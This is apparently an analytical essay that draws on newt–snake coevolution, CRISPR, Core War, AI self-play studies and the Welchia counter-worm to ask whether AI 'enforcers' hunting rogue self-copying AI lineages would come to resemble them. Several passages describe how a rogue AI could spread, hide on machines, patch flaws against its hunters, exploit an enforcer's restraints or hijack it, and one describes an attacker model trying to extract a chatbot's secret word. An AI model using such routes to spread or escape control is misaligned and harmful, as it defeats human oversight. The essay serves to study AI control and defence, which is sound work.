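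Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared newts and snakes at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They measured the poison in 383 newts and used earlier tests that had timed 2,449 snakes crawling before and after an injection of the poison. From these they calculated how much a local newt's poison would slow a local snake. If the snake would crawl at 15% to 85% of its normal speed, differences between individuals could affect which animals survived, so selection could act on both species. Outside that range, either all the snakes could eat all the newts safely or none could.

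More toxic newts generally lived alongside more resistant snakes, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But ten of the 28 places were outside the range, and at all ten the snakes' resistance exceeded the newts' toxicity. At six of them the newts had little or no poison and the snakes were about as resistant as their ancestors, so the race had probably never started. At the other four the newts were moderately to highly toxic, but the snakes were so resistant that they could eat any newt unharmed. At one of these four, Willow Creek in California, the snakes' extreme resistance comes from a change to a single amino acid.

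Each side therefore escalated a different trait, in some places by up to a thousandfold. A little more speed always helps a cheetah, but more resistance stops helping snakes once every snake in a population can safely eat every newt, so the snakes can win this race outright. An enforcer might win as completely if its owners could close the one security flaw that a rogue lineage needed to spread. They would then have no reason to make the enforcer faster or more ruthless.

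Hanifin and colleagues note that their result seems to contradict the life-dinner principle, which predicts that the prey should be ahead. One possible reason is that these newts are deadly, so a snake that attacks the wrong one may die rather than just miss a meal. The principle would likewise give less protection against convergence if a rogue AI could do lasting damage to its hunters, for example by taking over an enforcer and using it against them.

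Later work casts some doubt on whether both sides drove the race equally. In *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020) studied 169 snakes and 138 newts at nine places in Washington and Oregon. The newts' toxicity again matched the snakes' resistance, and the snakes had clearly adapted to their local newts. But the newts' toxicity depended mainly on how the newt populations were related to one another, and less on the local environment or the snakes. Matching levels therefore do not prove that each side drove the other. Similarly, an enforcer and a rogue lineage could both become faster because they were running on newer chips.

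### Parts taken from the enemy

Unlike cheetahs and impalas, microbes can acquire genes from their enemies. Bacteria host genetic parasites such as viruses and transposons (stretches of DNA that insert themselves into genomes). Over evolutionary time, genes have passed in both directions between these parasites and the cells that fight them.

CRISPR, widely known as a gene-editing tool, is a bacterial immune system. As Koonin and Makarova (2024) explain in *CRISPR in mobile genetic elements*, enzymes insert a fragment of an invader's DNA, called a spacer, into the bacterium's own genome. The cell later makes RNA copies of the spacer, which guide other enzymes to matching DNA, which those enzymes usually cut.

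Part of this system seems to have come from a parasite. *Casposons* (2014) describes a family of transposons that carry the gene for Cas1, one of the enzymes that insert the spacers, and traces the origin of CRISPR to them. Transposons spread by inserting their own DNA into a genome. The cell's defences seem to have adapted this method to insert an invader's DNA as a record of it.

Prokaryotes have captured mobile genetic elements many times and mostly use them for defence, according to Benler and Koonin (2022) in *Recruitment of Mobile Genetic Elements for Diverse Cellular Functions in Prokaryotes*. The cell can use the captured elements safely because they can no longer spread independently. They pass to the next generation only with the rest of the cell's genome, so they do well only if the cell does. The digital vermin in Vermeer's RAND proposal would still copy themselves, so their success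 would not depend on their owners' in this way.

Many other defence genes are on genetic elements that can still spread. Iranzo, Wolf and Koonin (2026) report in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of defense systems in mobile genetic elements* that biologists have found about 400 kinds of defence system in bacteria and other simple cells. Genetic parasites often carry these systems at higher rates than the cells' own chromosomes do. Biologists call the shared parts "guns for hire" because cells use them for defence and parasites use them to overcome defences or fight other parasites.

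A defence system carried by a parasite may not serve the cell. In *Microbial defenses against mobile genetic elements and viruses*, Rocha and Bikard (2022) argue that such systems presumably evolved to benefit the parasite. The cell also benefits when both face the same deadly virus, but the parasite may use its defences against rivals too. Iranzo and colleagues modelled two parasites that infect the same population of cells. If the two interfere only weakly with each other, they tend to carry defences that burden the cell little and protect it from more harmful parasites. If they interfere so strongly that they cannot coexist, they may carry defences that harm the cell but help them replace their rivals. Among the natural examples, this is the closest to an enforcer whose aims have changed. A protector that copies itself independently can harm its host when it benefits more from beating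 a rival than from keeping the host healthy.

Viruses have also acquired bacterial defenses. Seed, Lazinski and colleagues (2013), in *A bacteriophage encodes its own CRISPR/Cas adaptive response*, studied eleven related viruses, collected from patients in Bangladesh, that attack the cholera bacterium. Five of them carried a CRISPR system. Most of its spacers matched a stretch of bacterial DNA, about 18,000 letters long, that stops the virus from multiplying. The viruses were using CRISPR, itself a bacterial immune system, to destroy this defense.

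To test whether a virus needed this weapon, Seed and colleagues took one that had two spacers matching its host's defence. They removed one spacer and altered the bacterial DNA that the other matched. Either match alone was enough for normal infection, but with neither, only about 3.5 in 100,000 viruses got through. Seed and colleagues examined ten independent escapees, and every one had adapted by picking up a new spacer that matched the bacterial defence.

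The virus uses its immune system to attack a stretch of DNA that defends the bacterium but itself looks like a genetic parasite. Similar elements in other bacteria disrupt viruses in a way that helps the elements spread, and this can protect neighbouring bacteria.

Viruses can also overcome bacterial defences without copying them. Koonin and Makarova report that some related viruses disable the same bacterial defence with an unrelated enzyme that works by a completely different method. Biologists have identified hundreds of viral proteins that block CRISPR, and very few of them derive from CRISPR's own proteins. The cholera virus has a CRISPR system of unknown origin, unrelated to the one in its host. Other viruses carry only one or two spacers and use the host's CRISPR enzymes to attack competing viruses. A rogue AI could similarly lead an enforcer to attack a rival lineage without copying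 any of the enforcer's code.

### From evolved hunters to designed ones

Enemies become alike when both need the same ability to win, or when one can take parts from the other. Needing the same resource is not enough, and Brockhurst and colleagues note that species competing for a resource tend to evolve apart, which reduces the competition. An enforcer with its own data centre would also avoid much of the competition with rogue AI for resources.

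The comparison with designed systems fails first over who bears the burden of escalation. A cheetah has to sustain its own muscles, and this burden eventually stops the race. If an enforcer damages strangers' computers, the strangers bear the loss. In the model with equal stakes, halving γ doubles how far both sides escalate before they stop, and if γ is zero they never stop. Owners who judged an enforcer only by the number of copies it removed would be giving collateral damage zero weight. They could restore the limit by counting that damage against the enforcer.

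Engineers can also plan ahead, whereas the snakes at Willow Creek depended on a chance mutation. A security team can search for a complete solution and test it before using it. But planning can speed up convergence, because owners who expect to need a dangerous ability may build it before the enemy forces them to.

Exchanging parts is much easier in software than in nature. A bacterium has to acquire a working gene by accident, while an enforcer's engineers can copy a captured program in minutes and choose which parts to keep. A rogue AI that captures an enforcer may be able to do the same. Programs that evolve by fighting one another inside a simulated computer are a closer comparison here than animals.

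Finally, predators depend on their prey, and cheetahs that killed every impala would have to find other food or starve. An enforcer's owners, by contrast, want to destroy the rogue lineage completely, and may briefly accept burdens that no animal could bear for generations. Success would remove their reason for accepting those burdens, but the enforcer would not automatically lose the abilities they had given it. Unused traits can persist in nature too. Hanifin and colleagues reasoned that if highly resistant snakes gradually lost resistance they no longer needed, some mismatched populations would have intermediate levels, but they found none.

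## Programs bred to fight in Core War

In 1984 D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney created Core War, a game in which players write small programs that try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. One inspiration was a rumour Dewdney had heard about Creeper, a program that copied itself, and Reaper, which destroyed the copies. In January 2026 researchers reported that when a language model bred Core War programs through many rounds of fighting, programs from separate runs came to behave more alike.

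### How one program crashes another

The simulated memory is a ring, typically of 8,000 cells, and each cell holds one instruction. The programs start at random places and take turns, executing one instruction each. A program begins with a single process, which works through its instructions in order, and the program can start more processes. A process dies if it reaches an instruction called DAT, and a program loses when all its processes are dead. Any program can overwrite any cell, including those that hold its own code or its opponents'.

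*CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark for AI programmers, includes Dewdney's program *Dwarf* as an example. Dwarf attacks with four lines of code. The first adds four to a stored address, the second copies a DAT instruction to that address, and the third jumps back to the first. The fourth is the DAT instruction itself, which also stores the address. Each loop takes three turns, so in 6,000 turns Dwarf goes once round the ring and puts a DAT in every fourth cell. Because the ring has 8,000 cells, a multiple of four, Dwarf never overwrites its first three lines.

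Dwarf is a bomber. Other programs are replicators, which fill the memory with copies of themselves, or scanners, which look for an enemy before they strike. Scanners tend to beat replicators, replicators tend to beat bombers, and bombers tend to beat scanners. A scanner often begins by planting instructions that make its enemy start one useless process after another, which wastes the enemy's turns. Vermeer's digital vermin would use much the same method against a rogue AI.

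### The Digital Red Queen experiment

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) started with one program and had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, evolve a second that could beat it. The third program had to do well against the first two, the fourth against the first three, and so on. Each round's winner, or champion, stayed in the pool of opponents unchanged. They named the method after the Red Queen hypothesis because each new program faces a harder test than the one before.

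Each round is a small evolution experiment. An archive sorts programs by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use. The algorithm picks a program from the archive at random, the language model modifies it, and the new version fights the earlier champions. The new version enters the archive if its place there is empty or if it scores higher than the program already in that place. This preserves many kinds of program, including mediocre ones that might lead to something better. The results were worse when the researchers kept only a single best program. The language model is not given the battle results, so the improvement comes mainly from selection rather than deliberate redesign.

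The score, or fitness, of program i in a battle is

fitness(i) = sum over t = 1 to T of (N / T) × A_i(t) / (A_1(t) + … + A_N(t))

where N is the number of programs, T is the number of time steps, and A_i(t) is 1 if program i is still running at step t and 0 if it has crashed. In words, the programs still running at each step share N/T points equally. Suppose two programs fight and one crashes halfway through. Each earns half a point in the first half, and the survivor earns a whole point in the second, so the final score is 1.5 to 0.5. If neither crashes, they earn one point each.

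A program gets no points for crashing another. Every survivor benefits, whether or not it helped, because fewer programs then share the points. The formula therefore rewards outliving the others, and attacking is only one way to do that.

### Generalists and rock-paper-scissors

For comparison, Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written programs. For 96.3% of these opponents, at least one evolved program could win or draw. But the average evolved program could beat or draw with only 27.9% of them, so most were specialists adapted to one opponent.

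The main experiment consisted of 96 independent runs, each starting from a different human-written program. The researchers tested the champions in one-to-one battles against 317 human-written programs and measured the share that each champion beat or drew with. This share rose on average over the rounds, although the champions had evolved against only a small set of opponents. One of the better programs beat about 80% of the human-written programs and drew with another 4%.

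When each new program had to face the previous ten champions instead of only the latest, there were also 77% fewer cycles in which program A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A program that has to beat only the latest champion can win with an old trick that an earlier champion would have defeated.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, using a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of three. They added each new champion to the pool of opponents, and their programs won 61.7% of games against opponents that had not been in the pool. Programs from the best competing method won 78.0% against familiar opponents but only 34.2% against new ones. The larger pool may explain only part of the advantage against new opponents, because Li and colleagues also tested their candidates more thoroughly and gave extra weight to the hardest opponents.

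An enforcer's owners could apply this by testing each new version against old captured copies of the rogue AI as well as recent ones. Otherwise the rogue AI's lineage might return to a method that the enforcer could no longer handle.

### Alike in behaviour but not in code

Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its score against each of the human-written programs. They compared code using a model that turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. Over the rounds, champions from different runs became more alike in behaviour, but their code stayed about as varied as before. Sakana AI, which carried out the work with MIT, compares this in its summary, *Digital Red Queen*, to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats.

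The effect was weak. It did not appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only across many runs. On the curve they fitted, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

The champions that grew alike had also never fought one another, since they came from separate runs. They resemble each other as two predators do, such as the cheetah and the lion, so they are not an example of a hunter coming to resemble its prey.

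A list of scores also records how well a program did against each opponent but not how it fought. Two programs that beat every opponent would have identical lists even if one scattered bombs and the other copied itself, so some of the growing similarity may just reflect the programs' improvement. Kumar and colleagues also show evolved programs fighting each other with a variety of strategies. The measure of code may also pick up differences in names and comments that don't affect what a program does.

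Still, the distinction between behaviour and code is useful for judging an enforcer. An enforcer could share no code with a rogue AI and still hide from administrators and enter machines without permission. An inspector who compared only their code would miss this. Code does carry some information about behaviour. A simple statistical model given only the code of the evolved programs could explain about 46% of the variation in how many human-written opponents they could beat or draw with. Explaining the rest would require watching the programs run.

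Within each run, successive champions also changed less and less. This is closer to a hunter becoming like its target, because each champion had evolved to beat the ones before it. But the experiment's design explains at least part of the slowdown. Each new champion joins the opponents that the next one must beat, and it makes up half of a field of two but only a tenth of a field of ten, so the task changes less each round. The researchers also put the earlier champions into the archive at the start of each round, so a new champion could be a modified copy of a program it had to beat. An enforcer would descend from its targets in this way only if its owners built it from captured rogue code.

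### Many processes

The best programs started many processes and used little of the memory. Among programs with few processes, those that used more of the memory did better. Kumar and colleagues treat these results as a rough guide because they averaged scores from battles against different opponents.

Extra processes make a program harder to kill, because an opponent has to stop every one of them. They do not give it more computing power, because they share its one instruction per turn. A rogue lineage is also hard to remove because every copy has to be stopped. An enforcer that had to survive on a machine controlled by a rogue AI might also benefit from having several copies there. But one that worked from its owners' data centre would not need them, since losing a copy in the field would do it little harm.

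### Why this is weak evidence about enforcers

All the programs in Core War had the same goal and could make the same moves. Dawkins and Krebs would call this a symmetric arms race, so one would expect the winners to have similar abilities. Similar abilities among the winners would not show that police who chase criminals will start to behave like them.

The programs' aims could not converge either, because the fitness formula made survival every program's goal from the beginning. Core War therefore cannot show an enforcer beginning to pursue its own survival. It does suggest how owners could cause this by accident, if they judged each version of an enforcer by how long its copies lasted rather than by how many rogue copies it removed.

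The game also gives programs little chance to show the four traits. All programs take equal turns, so a program can get faster only by doing its work in fewer instructions. No program can seize memory from an owner, because nobody owns it. A program that overwrites the whole memory does no collateral damage, because the game has no bystanders. A small program may be hard for a scanner to find, but there is no administrator looking for it.

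Digital vermin resemble these programs more than Vermeer's other proposed design does, because they would compete with the rogue AI for the machine itself. The experiment suggests that selection would favour vermin that are hard to eliminate, which is worrying because people might later want to remove them.

A better test of convergence would add a third program that did useful work and could not defend itself. An attacker would try to take over the memory, and a defender would try to stop it but lose points whenever the useful program crashed. Researchers could then vary that penalty and see whether the defender became more careless as the attacker improved.

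### A pursuer and an evader

Some experiments have already given the two sides different roles. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) used a chase that the mathematician Rufus Isaacs analysed at RAND in 1951. The pursuer is faster but, like a car, cannot turn sharply, while the slower evader can turn at will. The language model GPT-4o wrote the programs that steered them, and each method the researchers tried produced 250 programs per side. The pursuer had 1,000 time steps to catch the evader. If it took n steps, the evader scored n/1000 and the pursuer scored 1 − n/1000.

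The same model wrote the programs for both sides, which had exactly opposed interests and kept adapting to each other. Their roles still called for different programs, and the best ones had little in common. The best pursuers needed elaborate search, simulating many possible moves or evolving a set of candidate directions before choosing where to steer. Good evaders used simple rules, such as working out where the pursuer was heading and moving away from that point.

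The conflict may not be the only cause of this difference. GPT-4o could write good pursuers even without information about how earlier ones had performed. Dharna and colleagues suggest that it had already learned much about controlling pursuit from textbooks and published code. The rules also fixed each side's speed and turning ability, so neither side could acquire the other's physical advantages.

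In their second game, an attacker tried to make a chatbot reveal a secret word and a defender tried to stop it. The researchers rejected any defender that failed to answer harmless questions, since blocking every question would protect the secret but make the chatbot useless. Within ten rounds of writing new defences, the defenders stopped all 18 attacks in a set that had beaten earlier defences. They won despite a rule that protected ordinary users, whereas Vermeer feared that such a rule would prevent hunter/killer AI from winning. But unlike a rogue AI, the 18 attackers could not adapt to the new defences.

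### Defenders with something to protect

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to an enforcer's situation, because the defender has to keep something working. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set an attacking agent against a repairing agent on a pharmacy management program with ten known security flaws. In each round the attacker looked for ways in and reported what it found, and then the defender changed the code. A defender can stop an attack by breaking the service, for instance by deleting an important file, so a repair counted as successful only if the service still worked.

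By the fifth round the defender's success rate had reached 90%, and its repairs had not disrupted the service at all. When the agents instead worked as a cooperative team, the disruption rate rose as high as 60%. So facing an attacker made the defender less destructive. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's reports, which identified the faulty file and code so precisely that the defender didn't need to make sweeping changes. A rogue AI would not send its hunters such reports. An enforcer that had to guess where a rogue copy was hiding would be in a position more like the cooperative team's.

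Unlike the defender in *RvB*, which repaired code, the defender in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had to fight for control of a machine. AI agents wrote programs to attack or protect a simulated self-driving car on a 60-metre route with no other traffic. The attackers sent the car's software false obstacles, speed limits of zero and requests to stop. At first the defender tried to repair these messages, and in the second of eight generations the car ran out of time in all five matches. In the third, the defender's new program bypassed the corrupted messages and sent driving commands straight to the controls, and the car reached its destination in all five matches.

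The new program had a built-in restraint. It stopped driving if it detected another program sending commands on the same channel. In the next generation, an attacker sent commands on that channel, so the defender's program stopped driving and the car crashed. A rogue AI would exploit a restraint in the same way if it hid on machines its enforcer was not allowed to enter.

By then both sides were sending commands to the same controls, so their methods had become more alike. But the defender's permissions had not changed, because the rules had let it drive the car from the start. It may not have copied the attackers either, since the attack Benaharon and colleagues describe on those controls came a generation later. The scoring could not show whether the defender was becoming careless about harm, because it measured the car's progress and speed but not its broader safety, and there was no other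 traffic to hit.

A second test used a simulated walking robot. The defender could again send commands, but the changes Benaharon and colleagues describe were to its checks on incoming data, such as a tighter limit on how far the robot could appear to tilt. Against attacks that could stop an undefended robot, the defended one reached its goal in only 11 of 90 trials, whereas the car had arrived in 18 of 40 matches. Taking over the controls may therefore work better than filtering bad data. If so, an enforcer's owners would be under pressure to let it take over. But the two tests used different tasks and different AI models, and the researchers ran the eight generations only once for each test.

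## Welchia, the worm that hunted the Blaster worm

The rumour about Creeper and Reaper that helped inspire Core War was largely true. Bob Thomas wrote Creeper in 1971 to show that a program could move between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself. In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson said that a bug might have kept such a program copying itself for ever, and that this possibility led to Reaper, which looked for Creepers and stopped them.

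Like Creeper, Reaper travelled through software that the operators of the other machines had agreed to install. Creeper could reach at most 28 machines, so Reaper could keep a list of those it had visited and determine when it had finished. When the interviewer asked Tomlinson in 2014 about a modern Reaper that would clear viruses from today's networks, he doubted that it was practical. Welchia was a similar attempt, made in 2003 without the permission of the machines' owners.

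### From Blaster to Welchia

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced a flaw in Windows that let outsiders run programs on other people's computers, and released a patch to fix it. Many owners did not install the patch. On 11 August a worm called Blaster, also known as LovSan, began spreading through the flaw. According to CERT/CC (2003), an American centre that coordinates responses to security incidents, Blaster made each computer it attacked download and run a file named msblast.exe. The new copy then began scanning, trying one network address after another in search of more vulnerable machines. In the first few hours the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes, and within a week it had passed 100,000.

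Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared on 18 August. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* lists two flaws it exploited: the one Blaster used and an older one in Microsoft's web server software. According to the security company F-Secure, Welchia then stopped any program with "msblast" in its name, deleted Blaster's file and tried to download Microsoft's patch. After that, it restarted the computer and scanned for more machines.

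Microsoft warned that Welchia installed the patch improperly, which could leave the flaw open and cause problems when the owner later tried to install it correctly. Welchia also looked for the patch in only four language versions, so a computer running Windows in French would presumably not have been patched.

Welchia's two files had the same names as ordinary Windows components, which made them harder to notice. But its author also restrained it, allowing only one copy to run on each machine and making it stop working once the computer's clock reached 2004. In a hidden message in the code that began "I love my wife & baby", the author wrote that the worm would remove itself that year.

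Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, did not believe that Welchia was benevolent, because it opened a back door on the machines it entered. In their view, it installed the patch to prevent double infection and deleted Blaster because it was a competing worm that made the machines unstable. Welchia's expiry date counts against this interpretation, since somebody collecting machines for later use would be unlikely to give them all up after four and a half months. But an owner who found Welchia on a computer in August 2003 could not have judged from its deletion of Blaster whether it was meant to help or to steal the machine.

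### The disruption

The best-documented damage was to the Navy-Marine Corps Intranet, an American military network that then had about 97,000 users. The Navy's antivirus software recognised Blaster and had kept it out. The Navy had also been testing Microsoft's patch and was preparing to install it the week Welchia arrived. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia infected thousands of machines before the antivirus company could supply a description of it, and that web services on 50,000 computers nearly came to a standstill.

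Welchia searched the network for the Blaster worm, which was not there. EDS, the contractor that ran the network, said in a report carried by the mailing list Information Security News that the search used up huge amounts of bandwidth. The shortage made it hard for EDS to send out the fix for Welchia.

Accounts of the scale differ. Weaver (2003), writing on the security mailing list Bugtraq that week, passed on a report that three quarters of the network was unusable, and thought this should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. Route Fifty's figure is closer to half. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reported that many users lost email and internet access but could still use the programs on their own computers. The Navy told IT World Canada that Welchia had affected only the unclassified part of the network.

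On 19 August Air Canada's staff had to check in passengers by hand at airports across the country, according to the Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations*. The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters* quoted the airline as saying the worm had not attacked its flight operations. In Kentucky the worm interfered with state computers that handled vehicle registration, food stamps and child support. An official there told CBS News, in *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*, that the worm did no real harm to a PC, but that its scans could slow a workstation so badly that it might as well have been switched off.

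A month later, on 23 September, the US State Department lost access for nine hours to the database it uses to check visa applicants for criminal records and links to terrorism, and it could issue no visas during that time. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* initially reported that a virus had crippled the database. A spokeswoman denied this the next day, according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*. She said Welchia had infected other computers in Washington, and the department had cut off the database as a precaution.

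The expiry date did not prevent this, because it was still three months away. According to F-Secure, an owner could make the worm expire early by setting the computer's clock forward to 2004 and restarting. This worked on one machine at a time, but the worm's author could not use it to recall every copy at once.

A second version of Welchia began to circulate in February 2004. Ullrich, in *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*, noted that it kept both of the first version's ways into a computer and added two more. It also removed a newer worm, MyDoom. The new ways in may have been a response to patching rather than to the worms it hunted. Owners had spent the intervening months closing the flaws that the first version used, so Welchia needed new ones, which put it in competition with the people whose computers it was supposed to protect.

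### Why a counter-worm has to match its target

Suppose 100,000 machines share a flaw, and two worms, a hunter and its target, spread through it. The target already holds 1,000 machines when the hunter holds 10. The first worm to reach a machine keeps it.

Let B be the number of machines the target holds and W the number the hunter holds, with B0 and W0 as the starting numbers. Each worm grows in proportion to its number of copies and to the number of machines still free. As free machines run out, both worms slow down by the same factor, so the shortage does not alter the relation between them, which is

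W / W0 = (B / B0)^r

where r is the hunter's spreading rate divided by the target's.

If both worms spread at the same rate (r = 1), each multiplies by about 99 before the free machines run out, and the hunter ends with 990 machines, or about 1%. To save half of the machines, the hunter has to grow from 10 to 50,000, a factor of 5,000, while the target grows from 1,000 to 50,000, a factor of 50. That requires 50^r = 5,000, so r = ln 5,000 / ln 50, or about 2.2.

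| Hunter's spreading rate compared with the target's | Share of machines the hunter ends with |
|---|---|
| Half | 0.1% |
| Equal | 1% |
| 1.5 times | 9% |
| Twice | 38% |
| 2.2 times | About half |
| Three times | 80% |

A worm that doubles every nine minutes, as Blaster did at first, can build a hundredfold lead in an hour, growing from 10 machines to 1,000. If the hunter spread at the same rate, every further nine minutes of delay would roughly halve its final share of the machines. An hour is a short time for a person to check a program and approve its release.

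Weaver and Ellis got similar results from a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, in which every copy of either worm tried 200 addresses a second. They released the hunter from a single machine once its target had infected 30 machines (0.01%). In the median of 100 runs, the hunter saved less than 3% of the machines, close to the 1 in 31 that the formula gives. A worm with those settings doubles about every 50 seconds early on, so the hunter started only about four minutes after its target. When they waited until 0.1% of the machines were infected, the hunter had a negligible effect. Even a hunter released at the same moment as its target would save only half the machines on average.

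They also doubted that a hunter could stay faster than its target. A worm spreads faster if it starts with a list of vulnerable machines, because it spends less time searching, but the malicious worm's author can supply a list too. If both sides do this, r stays close to 1 and the hunter's owners need another advantage, such as starting with more copies. At equal speed, a hunter launched from 1,000 of its owners' own computers would take about half of the machines. This is the kind of defender's advantage Vermeer had in mind, though the hunter would still have to break into the machines it takes.

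The easiest way to match a worm's targets is to copy the worm. Some researchers suggested modifying captured worms, including Blaster, so that they would remove the original. The modified worm would keep part of the original's method of attack, so it would go to the same machines.

Welchia did not become more like Blaster over time, because its author built it to break into computers the same way Blaster did. It is better evidence that a hunter of this kind needs some of its target's traits from the start. Welchia also scanned more aggressively than Blaster, though nothing required it to.

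### When the hunter can clean infected machines

*Encounter-based worms* (2007) describes the hunter as a predator that can *vaccinate* a healthy machine, by patching it before the prey arrives, and *terminate* its prey, by removing it from an infected machine. The hunter in the model above could only vaccinate, whereas Welchia could do both.

Suppose the two worms spread equally fast and start with the same numbers as before, but the hunter can take over the target's machines and the target cannot take them back. The hunter can now spread to every machine it does not hold, so the target's head start no longer decides who wins, and the hunter grows until it holds all 100,000.

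The head start still affects how much damage the target does first. If both worms spread at the same rate, the number of machines that at least one of them has reached follows an S-shaped curve, and the hunter's total follows a similar curve somewhat later. The difference between the two curves is the number of machines the target has at that moment. It peaks at some 82,000 after about ten doubling times and falls below 1,000 after about twenty. With a doubling time of nine minutes, the whole conflict would last about three hours. The target would have infected about 95% of the machines at some point, most of them for only an hour or two.

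A hunter that can clean infected machines would still win if it were slower than its target, but it would take longer. It therefore has much less need to match the target's speed, and its owners have time to test it and ask for approval. How much time they have depends on what the target does in the meantime. Blaster mostly slowed computers or made them restart, which their owners could tolerate for a day. A hunter would have less time against a rogue AI that could steal data or damage equipment within an hour.

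This assumes that the hunter can get into an infected machine. Weaver and Ellis report that attackers routinely close the flaw they came in by, to stop others from taking the machine. On Windows 2000, Blaster's attack left the machine invulnerable to a second attack even without a patch. They conclude that a hunter can reliably displace a worm only if the hunter's author knows of another flaw, the worm itself has a flaw, or the worm's author does not care. A rogue AI that patched each machine it took over would put its hunters back in the first model, where a hunter that starts late fails.

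It is unclear how much Welchia did to stop Blaster. Blaster's activity began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, as owners patched or disconnected their machines, and most of that decline had happened before Welchia appeared a week later. A year later, copies of Blaster were still scanning the internet from tens of thousands of networks.

### Why the search does harm

Each copy of a worm keeps sending out probes even when there is nothing left to find, so the traffic grows as the worm spreads and is heaviest once it has infected every vulnerable machine. If the hunter worm in Weaver and Ellis's simulation had infected all 300,000 machines, it would have sent 60 million useless probes a second. The traffic also harms people whose computers never had the flaw, because they share the network.

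Blaster scanned slowly, using ordinary connection requests. Welchia first sent each address a ping, a short signal to check whether a computer was there, and it sent these rapidly. Weaver and Ellis blamed a fault in this part of the program for flooding local networks, and judged Welchia far more disruptive to networks than Blaster. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Increase in ICMP scans* recorded a "remarkable increase" in ping traffic within hours. The antivirus company Symantec said in a statement published by Scoop that Welchia was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Unlike Vermeer's digital vermin, which would overload machines deliberately, Welchia overloaded networks by mistake.

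A hunter could reduce congestion by slowing down whenever the network was busy. Weaver and Ellis observe that it would then be considerably slower than a malicious worm, whose author has no reason to care about congestion. In the model without cleaning, halving the hunter's speed reduces its final share from 1% to 0.1%. The need for speed therefore leads directly to tolerating collateral damage, even if nobody wants the damage. A hunter that can clean infected machines has less need for speed, so it could do more to avoid congestion.

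### Bontchev's objections to good viruses

Researchers had been arguing about such programs long before Welchia. Fred Cohen, one of the first people to study computer viruses, had suggested that they might be useful, according to WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011). For *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994), Bontchev asked members of an online virus forum why they disliked the idea of useful viruses and sorted their answers into twelve objections.

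Half of the objections to good viruses were technical. The author of a virus cannot control where it goes, and antivirus programs may be unable to tell a good virus from a bad one. Even a good virus uses memory and processing time, and it may interfere with other software. If it has a bug, its author cannot easily find and correct every copy. Finally, a program that does not copy itself could do the same job with less risk.

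The first ethical and legal objection was that the virus alters people's data without their permission. They may also lose their right to technical support, as happened to a lawyer with poor sight whose screen software company refused to help until the infection was gone. An attacker could spread harmful code by adding it to a good virus, and writers of malicious viruses could use the good virus as an excuse. The last two objections were psychological. People lose trust in a machine they do not control, and the word "virus" already has a bad name.

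Bontchev found that a virus written to remove other viruses was open to ten of the twelve objections he considered. Such viruses already existed, and some removed others only to take their place. Den_Zuko, for example, replaced the Brain virus with itself. Welchia later confirmed several of the technical objections, especially the one about bugs, because nobody could correct its faulty scanning after its release.

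Asking for permission would not be enough. Bontchev imagined a virus that stopped to request consent on a hospital computer while a patient urgently needed the equipment the computer controlled. He proposed that the program do nothing until the owner sent it a signed invitation. The program and the machine would each prove their identity with cryptographic keys, and signed messages could update the program or shut it down.

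His best example was an antivirus program that copied itself to every computer logging in to a company's network. Users could refuse it, but the company would then keep them off the network. In 2011 WeLiveSecurity described automatic antivirus updating as "Pretty much how we do it now". So self-copying alone need not make a hunter dangerous. The danger comes mainly from entering computers without permission, which an enforcer would have to do whenever a rogue AI controlled a machine without the owner's knowledge.

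### The case against white worms

In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier (2008) explains why the idea of a beneficial worm keeps coming back. Persuading people to install patches is tedious, while writing a worm to do it is an interesting technical problem. He objects to skipping the persuasion, because the worm forces people to do what its author wants.

Weaver and Ellis define a white worm as one released with allegedly good intentions that gets into computers by exploiting a flaw. They argue that people with lawful access to a machine don't need a worm, because they can install a patch-management system, a small program that receives and applies updates, and that releasing a worm without lawful access is a crime. A government's permission would not settle the legal question, because the worm might enter computers in another country, where that country's laws apply. If it did enough damage there,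 that country might treat it as an act of war.

Testing is also difficult because a hunter written in response to a new worm has to be ready within minutes, while a careful administrator may spend weeks testing a single patch. Preparing the hunter in advance and releasing it automatically would save time, but the best worm detectors known at the time still raised a false alarm about once a day. A false alarm could release a disruptive worm when there was nothing to fight.

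Some designers had tried to confine the worm to approved networks. Weaver and Ellis replied that a laptop might carry it to another organisation that used the same private addresses, where it would spread from machine to machine. They expected a patch-management system to be faster than any worm, because it already has a list of its machines and can update them all at once without searching for them.

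Researchers who modelled active defences were more hopeful about a limited use. In *Comparing passive and active worm defenses*, Liljenstam and Nicol (2004) compared measures that block or slow a worm with measures that patch machines or remove infections, using epidemic models that accounted for the network between machines. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* proved that different kinds of active defence can be ranked by their ability to fight a worm. It also assessed each defence's effect on the network, including the total bandwidth used by the worm and the defence and the peak rate of scanning. Such figures partly address the Navy's experience, because a network's owner can use them to reject a hunter that would overload the network.

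They accepted that acting without a machine owner's knowledge raises serious legal and ethical questions, so they proposed using active defences inside networks that belong to a single company or government agency, where the owner can authorise the hunter. This deals with consent, but not with Weaver and Ellis's point that such an owner could use patch management instead.

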